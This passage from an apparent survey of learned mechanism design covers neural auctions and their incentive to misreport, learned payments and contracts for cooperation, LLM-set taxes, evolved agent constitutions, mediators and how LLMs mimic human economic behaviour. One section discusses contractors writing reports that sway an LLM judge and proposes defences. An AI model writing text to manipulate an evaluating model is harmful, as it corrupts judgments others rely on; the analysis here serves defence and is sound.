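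Developers can also use a stronger search during training. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the auction may then overfit to that search, and that its regret may not stay low if the distribution of bidders' values changes. Auctions that are truthful by construction have neither problem, and with two bidders and two items GemNet earns about as much as RegretNet. But GemNet's price correction is impractical when there are many items. Approximate methods are therefore most useful for large auctions, where their regret is also hardest to measure.

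### Looking inside CITransNet

In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of a trained auction give bidders an incentive to lie. They studied a CITransNet auction with two bidders and five items. One of the network's hidden layers contains 64 numbers for each pair of bidder and item, and these are hard to interpret individually. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that approximates these numbers by combining at most 32 features from a dictionary of 512. Replacing the original numbers with these approximations barely changed the auction's allocations and payments.

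A language model then described each feature from examples, such as "the bidder wins a lot and pays little". In a separate test, the model used these descriptions to predict when features would be active. When it predicted that a feature was active, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kong and colleagues next switched each feature off, halved it and doubled it. For 165 features, this steadily moved an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's payoff in the predicted direction. They repeated the search for profitable lies at each strength. Strengthening a feature significantly raised regret in 26 cases and lowered it in 17. Doubling either of two features raised regret by about 0.03, a large change for an auction of this kind. Both features are active when a bidder pays little for what she wins, so strengthening them may make imitating such a bidder more profitable.

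The audit is less useful for repairing an auction. The strongest regret-raising feature had about 16 times the effect of the strongest regret-lowering one. The search for lies also used only 20 starts and 200 steps in each of three repeats, and an earlier study by You and colleagues found that even 100 starts and 200 steps missed most of CITransNet's regret. A feature that appears to lower regret may therefore only make the lies harder to find.

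### Who could find the lie?

To search for lies in this way, a bidder needs to know the rule and something about the other bids. If the platform keeps the network secret, she has to learn about the rule from the results of her own bids over many auctions. Regret measures the gain from the best lie for each set of rival bids, as if she could see those bids before choosing her own. Suppose one lie gains 0.1 when her rival bids high and loses 0.1 when he bids low, while another lie does the opposite. Her regret is 0.1, but if both cases are equally likely and she can't see his bid, neither lie gains anything on average.

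A bidder with a copy of the network and a good guess at the other bids could search for a profitable lie with little computation, because she only has to check her own situation rather than the thousands an auditor has to check. The 1.2-hour search by You and colleagues covered 10,000 auctions, or less than half a second each, although processing many at once lowers the average time. The bidder can also bid honestly whenever the gain is small and lie in the few cases where it is large. Even ALGnet's regret of 0.0047 could then be worth exploiting, since it comes to $47,000 per auction if each item is worth up to $10 million.

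Bidders without the skill or software to search for profitable lies would be at a disadvantage. Curry and colleagues give the example of Boston's former school assignment system, in which some parents gained by misreporting their preferences while others did not. The city replaced it with a strategy-proof system for reasons of fairness.

Regret also does not predict what happens when every bidder searches for a profitable lie, because it is calculated as if the other bidders were honest. In the earlier pay-your-bid example, revenue halved once both bidders adjusted their bids. A study by You and colleagues measured how much a single bidder could gain by lying to RegretFormer, but not how much the auction would earn if every bidder lied.

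## Can learned rewards and contracts make self-interested agents cooperate?

A designer can pay participants for some actions and fine them for others without changing the rules of the game. Researchers mostly test this approach on *social dilemmas*, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each participant has some reason not to.

### The smallest payment that works

Suppose Anna and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives Anna's payoff and then Ben's.

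| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Anna defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anna gains 1 by defecting whatever Ben does, since she gets 4 instead of 3 if he cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and earn 1 each.

If a designer pays each player slightly more than 1 when both cooperate, cooperation becomes a best response to cooperation, at a total cost of slightly more than 2. However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0. The designer can remove that equilibrium by also promising slightly more than 1 to a lone cooperator. Cooperation is then the best choice whatever the other player does, and the extra promise costs nothing as long as both cooperate. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues,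 2024) works through a version in which mutual defection pays 2 each. In that version, a lone cooperator needs a payment of 2, while two cooperators still need only 1 each.

A fine of slightly more than 1 for defecting would work equally well. Requiring the defector to pay that amount to the other player would work just as well and would need no outside money.

Other dilemmas have only one of the two reasons to defect. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but not against a defector. In Stag Hunt, players have reason to defect only if they expect the other player to defect.

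### From rewards to fines

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design: Learning to Promote Cooperation*, trained a designer on all three games. The players were two simple learners, each with a single parameter that set its probability of cooperating, initially 25%. The designer observed both moves and could add or subtract up to 3 from each player's payoff. It maximised the players' total payoff before these adjustments, minus a small penalty that grew with the size of the adjustments.

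The adjustments affect that total only by changing the players' later behavior, so the designer looks one learning step ahead, as in the earlier tax example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each switch from defection to cooperation adds 2 to the total, so the designer encourages cooperation from the start.

The table gives the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
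|---|---|---|---|
| No designer | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the designer, after 4,000 games | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 games after the designer stops | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Designer that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Designer that estimates payoffs from sampled games | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The designer first rewarded cooperation and later switched to fining defection, because its cost term counts a fine the same as a reward of equal size. When players cooperate 25% of the time, a reward of 1 for cooperating costs an average of 0.25 per player, while a fine of 1 for defecting costs 0.75. When they cooperate 99% of the time, the reward costs 0.99 and the fine 0.01. A designer that could keep the fines as revenue would not have this reason to start with rewards.

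By the end of training the designer rarely had to intervene, but cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still collapsed without the threat of a fine. In Stag Hunt a temporary subsidy was enough, because cooperation is already the best response to a cooperator. Results in Chicken were in between and varied widely from run to run.

Redistribution was least reliable in Stag Hunt, where the spread of results is consistent with seven runs reaching about 99% and three staying near zero. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best intervention there is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution cannot do. But a transfer of slightly more than 1 from a defector to a lone cooperator would also have solved the game, so the designer sometimes failed to learn a good rule that was available to it.

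The last row of the table is closest to a real application, since an outside designer would rarely know the exact average payoffs. The designer also handed out four to eleven times as much per game when it worked from samples instead of exact averages.

### Agents that pay each other

In LIO, the method introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents reward one another without a central designer. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate network that sets how much reward it gives the others for their actions.

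One test is a game called Escape Room. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each of those agents loses 1. With two agents, one of which must pull the lever, the best total is 9. An agent using ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering that rewarding the lever-puller is worthwhile, because the algorithm credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. The lever-puller's behaviour changes only in later episodes, after it has updated its policy.

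LIO deals with this delay by repeating four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy, counting the payments it received as reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments in the direction that would have raised its own reward from the game in the second episode, differentiating through the others' updates in step 2.

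In Escape Room, groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 and 8, respectively. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals, and learners that could give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded in only some runs. LIO also came close to the upper limit set by central training in Cleanup, a small grid world where apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One of the two agents learned to clean, and the other learned to harvest apples and reward the cleaner.

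When an LIO agent rewarded another agent, its own reward from the game did not fall. The reward it gave counted only as a weighted penalty in step 4. In Cleanup the weight was 0.0001, so giving a reward of 2 added a penalty of 0.0002. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the weight was zero, and the proof that two LIO agents end up cooperating there also leaves out the penalty. Yang and colleagues found that a heavier penalty could reduce the rewards agents gave to zero before the recipients had learned to respond to them.

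Results also depended on who received the payments. When the researchers paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate but defected itself. A payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to make the partner cooperate, and it leaves the partner hardly better off than under mutual defection.

In a one-sided version of Escape Room, the ordinary learner kept pulling the lever even when the payments did not cover its cost, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the learner having largely stopped exploring by then. A learner that kept exploring would have found that it did better by staying put. A designer that trains on ordinary learners may therefore underestimate how much it has to pay.

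Payment rules can also deteriorate when everyone complies. Late in training on Cleanup, the harvester began to pay its partner for firing the cleaning beam even when the beam missed the waste. By then the partner nearly always hit, so the harvester had probably unlearned the distinction between hits and misses.

LIO requires information about how the recipients learn. One version estimates their policies from observed behaviour, but it solved Escape Room more slowly and still assumes that they learn by policy gradient. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) moved the payment network to a central designer, so participants no longer need to be LIO agents. The designer subtracts what it pays from its score, which lowers the best result in the two-agent Escape Room from 9 to about 8. They also used the method to set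 taxes in the AI Economist's simulated world and report that it achieved a better trade-off between productivity and equality than the alternatives did, though with only four runs per method.

### Contracts that agents can refuse

LIO agents cannot refuse a payment. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it, and the program then enforces it.

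Anna could propose a contract that makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. If Ben refuses, both will defect and earn 1 each. If he accepts, both will cooperate and earn 3 each, so he should accept. But Anna could also demand a signing fee of almost 2. Ben would still gain slightly by accepting, and Anna would end up with almost 5. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the possible contracts are varied enough and agents play in equilibrium, the agreed contract always maximises total welfare. In these equilibria, the proposer keeps the entire gain. Capping transfers could make the outcome fairer but might reduce welfare. The guarantee of maximum welfare fails if several agents can propose contracts.

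They tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games, including Cleanup and a traffic game in which an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 per step of delay and each car loses only 1, but the cars will not hold back unless the ambulance compensates them. People wrote the terms of each contract in advance, and the agents chose only a single number, such as a price between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste removed.

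In the more complex games, agents often settled on a poor contract because they had not yet learned how everyone would behave under better ones. The researchers therefore trained the agents under random contracts for the first 90% of training, and only then let them propose and vote. This method matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents in nearly every complex game, and it did better than agents that trained separately or could only give gifts. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and little conflict. The single controller is not an upper limit on performance, since the number of joint actions it must choose among grows exponentially with the number of agents.

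### Paying for results

Ivanov and colleagues went further by having the designer learn when to pay as well as how much. Their designer, which economists call the principal, is an outsider that can pay agents but not fine them. In the single-agent version, it sees only the results of the agent's work.

Suppose effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the probability of a good result from 0.1 to 0.9. If the designer pays b for a good result, effort is worthwhile for the agent when 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. If a good result is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the designer, it keeps 0.5 on average when it pays 1, compared with 0.16 when it pays nothing. The agent receives 0.9 on average for effort that costs 0.8, and this surplus of 0.1 arises because the designer cannot pay for effort directly.

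For a series of decisions, the training program alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and improving the contracts. With T steps, this reaches an equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds, because behaviour settles at the last step first and then at each earlier one. At every step, the designer offers the contract that is best for it from then on. It therefore cannot rely on threats it would later prefer not to carry out, so it may earn less than a Stackelberg leader, which can commit to such threats in advance.

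The larger experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent earn 1 for each coin of their own colour and 0.2 for each coin of the other colour. Selfish agents take both kinds. On a 7 by 7 grid, the designer found payments that raised total welfare to its best level and cost just over 30% of that welfare. Ivanov and colleagues then fixed the payment rule and trained new agents under it. Welfare and cost hardly changed, and the agents followed the designer's recommendations in 80–90% of situations. Giving the agents a fixed share of total welfare, with the same budget, worked much less well because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

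The first attempt on a smaller, 3 by 3 grid failed. New agents found strategies that earned them 5–10% more than following the recommendations, and welfare fell short of the best level. A payment slightly below the threshold can lose the agent's cooperation entirely, and even a small error in the designer's estimates can cause such a shortfall. If the designer's estimate of each action's value to the agent is off by at most E, the designer may overrate the recommended action by E and underrate another by E, so an extra incentive of 2E covers both errors. In the small Coin Game, the researchers raised payments by 10% of total welfare, which restored welfare and compliance.

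The newly trained agents used deep Q-learning, like the agents in the designer's training. The experiment therefore tests whether the payments work on new agents, but not whether they work on agents that learn by a different method.

### Other learners and larger groups

A designer has to assume something about how participants respond. Earlier studies that Helou summarises show that if participants might respond in any way, the designer cannot guarantee that its average loss will shrink with experience. Fairly weak assumptions are enough to restore the guarantee, such as that participants choose whichever action has worked best so far.

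The largest groups of agents appear in theoretical work. Helou describes a 2025 result by Scheid and colleagues that when agents are linked in a tree, payments between neighbours are enough to steer the whole group to the best joint action. Widmer and colleagues (2025) study a mediator that steers a large population of no-regret learners without knowing the environment exactly. According to Helou, *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) shows that contracts paying a fixed share of the results can treat different types of agents fairly while keeping welfare high. The deep-learning experiments with LIO and contracts involved at most eight agents, so there is much less evidence that learned payments work in large groups whose behaviour is hard to describe mathematically.

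Participants may also notice that the designer is learning. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose work Helou also describes, consider agents that deliberately mislead the designer about what they want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anna could reject every offer below 2 until the designer concluded she would not cooperate for less.

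## What changes when language models write the rules or live under them?

Most of the designers described so far learned by changing the parameters of a neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can also improve at a task without changing its parameters if its prompt contains a record of earlier attempts and their scores. This is called *in-context learning*. Suppose a language model has to find the best tax for the single worker in the earlier example. Its prompt shows that a rate of 20% raised 16, 90% raised 9 and 50% raised 25. The model proposes 45%, the worker responds, and the program adds the new rate and its revenue of 24.75 to the record. The model needs no gradient, since the record already reflects the worker's response, provided that she had time to adjust before the program measured the revenue.

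### A tax designer that learns from its prompt

*LLM Economist* uses this loop to set income taxes for 100 simulated workers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, runs both the workers and the designer. The program draws each worker's skill from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data and gives her a short biography, such as that of a 45-year-old teacher who wants the wealthy to pay more for public services. She chooses how many hours to work each week, from 0 to 100, and earns her skill times her hours. Her prompt includes hints based on her history, such as that working less lowered her utility, so she should work more.

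The designer sets a marginal rate for each income bracket. Once per tax year, which lasts 128 steps, it can move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedules so far. Some instructions encourage it to explore new rates, and others to exploit the ones that have scored best. In one version of the simulation, the language model also uses each worker's biography to judge whether she would be satisfied with her tax. Dissatisfied workers lose utility.

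With 128-step years, the designer reached about 90% of the researchers' reference optimum. Shorter years gave worse results.

| Steps in a tax year | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (% of reference optimum) | 62 | 65 | 85 | 90 | 90 |

Workers took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change, so when tax years were short, the designer scored taxes on the behaviour of workers who were still adjusting. Removing the instruction to explore from the prompt lowered welfare from 85% to 78% of the optimum, and removing the instruction to exploit lowered it to 63%. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o raised the result from 90% to 98%.

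The objective has a flaw that a better designer might exploit. It divides each worker's utility by her current pre-tax income and adds up the results. A worker with an income of 50 and a utility of 100 contributes 2. If a new tax leads her to earn 25 and her utility falls to 60, she contributes 2.4, so the score rises although she is worse off.

### Did it beat the Saez formula?

*LLM Economist* claims in its abstract that the learned taxes improve on the Saez formula, but in its list of contributions that they reach similar welfare. The results contradict the abstract. With the seven US tax brackets, the learned schedule produced 93% more welfare than the current federal rates, while the Saez schedule produced 114% more, or about 11% more than the learned one. The Saez schedule also won in a simpler setting with three brackets. Even "similar" overstates the result, since the researchers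 report that the designer fell 10–35% short of the Saez optimum.

However, the experiment doesn't show how well the Saez formula would have done on its own, because the researchers built the Saez schedules from the designer's solution. In the seven-bracket case, they tried changes around the learned schedule and kept the best one, instead of applying the formula. A search like this can hardly do worse than its starting point, so its 11% lead mainly shows that the designer had missed a better schedule nearby.

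In a further experiment, the workers elected a designer every year from candidates who published platforms. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the winner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on the winner's tax.

A language model can also test rules before setting them. In *Economic World Model* (2026), the designer proposes several taxes, simulates each in a learned model of the economy and picks one. When the goal was economic output, this method earned 6–7% more reward than choosing a tax directly. The designer generally chose lower and less progressive taxes, and people worked more.

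### Rules written as code or plain language

A trained auction network is hard to inspect, but a language model can write rules that people can read. Suppose a town has to place a library for three people who live 0, 4 and 11 km along a road. Building at the average of the reported locations puts the library at 5 km, and the person at 11 could pull it to 8 by claiming to live at 20. Building at the median puts it at 4 km, and nobody can bring it closer to their own home by lying. A reader who sees "median" in a short program can recognise a rule that theorists have already proved strategy-proof.

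*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) searches for rules of this kind. Each candidate is a short description of an idea, together with Python code that carries it out. A language model writes variations on existing candidates, and the program scores them and keeps the best. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) also aims for rules that people can understand.

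In *The Gardens of EDEN (Economic Design Engine)*, Akintola (2025) used GPT-5.1 to evolve rules for a queue, including who may join, who must leave and what people learn about their position. Three runs cost $10.55 in total and scored 14.00 on average, which equals the theoretical optimum. The rules from all three runs gave people no information about the queue, as in the theoretical solution. But the theory was already published, and Akintola accepts that it may have been in GPT-5.1's training data. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can solve a problem whose answer is unknown.

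Other researchers evolve rules in ordinary language. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a *constitution*, a list of rules in order of priority, for six language-model agents on a small grid. The agents gather materials for two building projects, and every ten turns the program eliminates whoever has contributed least. The score rewards building and survival and penalises attacks and theft. The maximum score is 0.6 because only two agents can survive. Over 30 rounds, a language model rewrote promising constitutions, and the program tested each new one in two simulations.

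The evolved constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for a human-written one that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 for one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. The last improvement the search found was a rule to deposit materials immediately. The agents also almost stopped sending messages, which freed their turns for work. The human-written constitution was a weak baseline, though, because it consisted of general principles. A person who knew the scoring system could have written more specific instructions.

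A constitution of this kind is text in the agents' prompts. Unlike a tax or an auction, it doesn't change the reward for any action, so it works only if the agents obey it. A designer who tests it on obedient agents learns little about what would happen if some had reasons to ignore it.

### Rules from outside or rules by vote

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved constitutions with rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves. In one of the games, each of six agents receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the agents, so each token contributed returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the agent who contributed it. Agents can also spend a token to make another agent lose three.

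The evolved constitution told agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing the constitution.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules by vote | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier changed to 0.75, the evolved constitution went from best to worst. The scores are hard to interpret because their largest component is supposed to measure use of the pool, which isn't worth encouraging when the pool shrinks. But the failure is clear without the scores, because if six agents contribute 10 tokens each, they each get back 7.5, so everyone loses a quarter of their income by obeying the constitution. The voting agents could see the new multiplier, but nobody had evolved the constitution again.

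Niranjani and colleagues also found that none of the 30 groups that made their own rules proposed paying to punish others, and they suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their members. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only ten of those groups played the game with punishment tokens, and the voted rules did include a 5% penalty for low contributions, though without a way to enforce it.

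In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), two factions evolved separate constitutions in a similar game. One faction started as cooperators and the other as free-riders. After 30 generations both scored about 0.78, apparently because the free-riders had learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment. But when the free-riders' constitution was evolved only to lower the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged about 0.20. The search was also sensitive to noise. In a grid world, a purely hostile constitution kept its advantage when the program tested each candidate in five simulations, but lost it when the program used two.

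### Mediators for AI agents

A *mediator* offers to act for participants. Suppose a mediator in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma promises to cooperate for Anna and Ben if both delegate to it, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Anna gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for herself. If Ben plays for himself, delegating gives her the same result as defecting. So she never does worse by delegating, and the mediator doesn't have to pay anyone.

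Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested mediators and three other mechanisms on six language models in four social dilemmas. The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and chose among them by vote. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates, the average results were

- 7 with no mechanism,
- 23 to 32 when agents met new partners and could see their past behaviour,
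- 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly,
- 70 with mediators, and
- 80 with contracts that moved payoffs between agents.

All of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. Contracts produced the most welfare, but the models shared it unevenly. Two versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 and GPT-4o earned 45. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned most, cooperation under repetition, mediators and contracts rose to nearly 100.

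A mediator can also intervene earlier, when people choose which agents to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two firms whose agents bargain over a contract. Each firm can choose a costly or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that gives it more bargaining power. In equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, the second firm adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, total welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest total for any combination of models and tool use. But the second firm earns slightly less, so it would have reason to oppose the ban. The payoffs are invented to illustrate the argument.

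### When the participant writes to the judge

Auctions usually accept only numbers, but a language model can also read a contractor's plan or an expert's advice, decide whether to follow it, and later decide how much to pay for it. This creates a new weakness, because the text can sway the model. A contractor could describe her plan so that almost any result looks like a success.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes that a report may inform a decision but must not supply the answers used to assess the report. For example, a contractor's report can help her win a job moving a company's software to a new system, but her payment should depend on evidence the report cannot influence, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

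In practice some influence will remain. Della Penna proves that honest advice still pays best if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than a dishonest one when the judge is out of reach, D is the adviser's own stake in the decision, L is the most that the verdict can change her payment, and ε is the most that her report can shift the verdict's probabilities. Suppose γ is $150, D is $50 and L is $1,000. Honesty is then safe if her report can shift the verdict's probabilities by less than 5 percentage points. Doubling all payments raises γ to $300 and L to $2,000, but the limit on ε rises only to 6.25 points. Raising all payments further in the same proportion can make her stake in the decision negligible, but the limit never reaches 7.5 points, so higher payments can't make up for a judge who is more easily swayed than that.

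Random audits help because a report can't influence a payment based on independent evidence. Testing the judge from outside is less useful because, as with lies to a large auction, there are too many possible texts to check. Della Penna therefore recommends designing the judge so that no single report can change the verdict much, for example by adding randomness. These measures don't prevent advisers from colluding or make a poor judge accurate. The results are theorems rather than measurements of real judges, but earlier research that Della Penna cites found that language models favour their own text. An adviser might therefore gain by writing her report with the model that will judge it.

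### Do language models respond to incentives as people do?

A designer writing rules for AI agents needs to know how language models themselves behave. If the rules are meant for people, the simulated workers have to respond as people would, and recent tests suggest that they often don't.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the histories of real US households and asked them to predict what each household did or answered next. On questions about responses to policies and economic shocks, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had 13.6% less numerical error than a forecast that households would not respond. But the leading models exaggerated many responses. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of a permanent 10% rise in income, while these models predicted 30–40%.

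When language models act as the households, they can err in the opposite direction. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a Nepalese town with 100 agents and gave 20 of them 5,000 rupees each. After thirteen simulated days, those agents had spent only 3–4% of the money, while human households typically spend 20–50%. Thirteen days is a short time to spend a windfall, but other responses were also weak. When tourists arrived at twelve times the usual rate, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, yet wages barely moved and the agents changed only 0.3% of menu prices. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so a tax designed for workers simulated by one model might not suit those simulated by another.

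Language models are better at predicting which of two rules people will find harder than at predicting the errors people will make. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people in laboratory auctions. People stray further from the theoretical bid in first-price than in second-price auctions, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while most of the models that made errors bid too little. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid almost perfectly, which made it a poor guide to human mistakes. Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to the model that runs the workers in *LLM Economist*, made large errors and, unlike people, strayed further from the theoretical bid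 in second-price auctions.

Correctly ranking two auction formats may be enough to choose between them, but a tax designer needs to know how strongly people respond to taxes, because the best rate depends heavily on this.

Larger models generally reproduce human behavior more closely. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed to reproduce the results of six of nine laboratory experiments, while one with 72 billion reproduced seven. But a model can match the average effect without matching the variation among people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that human answers often form several distinct groups, while a language model's answers usually cluster around one. A designer who tests a rule only on language models could therefore miss a minority of people who respond very differently.

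Training a language model on human data improves its predictions of people's behavior, but less for responses to policies and shocks, which a designer most needs to predict. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on household surveys and averaged 16 of its predictions. It slightly outperformed Fable 5.1 on the kinds of numerical question it had trained on. Its training left out responses to policies and shocks. Its error on those fell, but was still 13% higher than the error from predicting no response at all.

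## Do rules learned on simulated people work on real people?

The most direct way to check a learned rule is to test it on real people, but few teams have done this. In the Good Shepherd experiment described earlier, a learned rule for dividing a pool did well with people, as it had in simulation. Other teams have tested a tax, several rules for sharing money, and a designer that rearranges social networks. They all recruited strangers online, put them in groups of four to sixteen, and paid them partly according to how well they did.

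### A tax schedule on Mechanical Turk

In the 2020 version of the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people in the US recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four gathered wood and stone and built houses in five-minute games. They played under the learned tax, the Saez formula, the US federal tax and no tax, in random order. Each player earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility.

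The game differed from the simulation in several ways:

- Players could not trade, because the team found no trading interface that people could use.
- Moving and gathering required no labour, and building a house required 50% more.
- The designer did not change the rates each year. The team used a single fixed schedule, with higher rates than the other taxes on middle incomes.
- People earned less than the simulated workers, so the team divided the bracket boundaries by three.

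The loss of trade is probably the most important change, because Zheng and colleagues later found that much of the learned tax's advantage came from its effects on trade between workers.

The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It did significantly better than all three alternatives on welfare weighted towards poorer players. In simulation, a designer that could adjust its rates every year had a 16% advantage over the Saez formula. That advantage did not appear among people, but they played under a fixed schedule, which had only been competitive with the Saez formula in simulation. People's behaviour therefore roughly matched the prediction.

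The evidence is thin, however. The two results come from separate batches of 51 and 60 games, or about 13 to 15 games per tax. The researchers had dropped another 14 games in which players produced fewer than 1,000 coins, mainly to remove connection failures and inactive players. But productivity is part of what they were measuring, so this could also have removed the worst results of a tax that discouraged work. In the first batch, they also treated each player as a separate observation, which makes the result look more certain than it is because all four players in a game share the same equality and productivity.

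Zheng and colleagues chose the schedule from several that had done at least as well as the alternatives in simulation. They report, without figures, that high-entropy designers, which still chose their rates fairly unpredictably, transferred less well. If they learned this from trials with people, the final result is partly due to their picking a schedule that already worked on people.

### Training a designer to win votes

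Zheng and colleagues chose the social welfare function themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a designer to win votes.

In their game, one of four players receives 10 coins every round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. As in the Good Shepherd's game, players contribute to a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it. The researchers compared the learned rule with three handwritten rules. Suppose the players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and the three handwritten rules divide it as follows.

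| Rule | Rich player, gave 5 of 10 | Gave 4 of 4 | Gave 2 of 4 | Gave 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian (by coins contributed) | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian (by share of endowment contributed) | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0 |

Contributions fell over time under equal shares. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but leaves the initial inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example gets back less than she put in. Koster and colleagues tried this rule on people and found that rich players contributed less when the others were poorer.

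The learned rule came from a repeated loop:

1. People play under various rules, and the researchers record their choices.
2. The researchers train behavioural clones on those choices.
3. The designer trains on the clones to win as many of their votes as possible.
4. New people play under the resulting rule and a rival, then vote. Their records go into the next round of training.

A clone takes as input every player's endowment, latest contribution and payout, and keeps a memory of earlier rounds. It outputs a probability for each number of coins its player might contribute next, and training raises the probability of the contribution the person made. A separate formula determines the clones' votes. A clone is more likely to vote for the rule that paid it more relative to its endowment, and this relative payout was the best predictor of votes in pilot tests.

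The designer trained for 10,000 updates. For each update, clones played 512 games under the designer's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among hand-written rules. The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order. The players then voted on which rule to use in a last paid game. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the vote, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The 54.5% seems slightly too high, because the votes broken down by endowment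 add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%.

### Where the clones' predictions failed

The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) gives the breakdown and the clones' votes. The table shows the learned rule's share of the vote against two rivals. A designer trained on payoff-maximising players produced the second rival, shown in the last column.

| Endowments | Against liberal egalitarian: people | Against liberal egalitarian: clones | Against the rule trained on payoff-maximisers: people |
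|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
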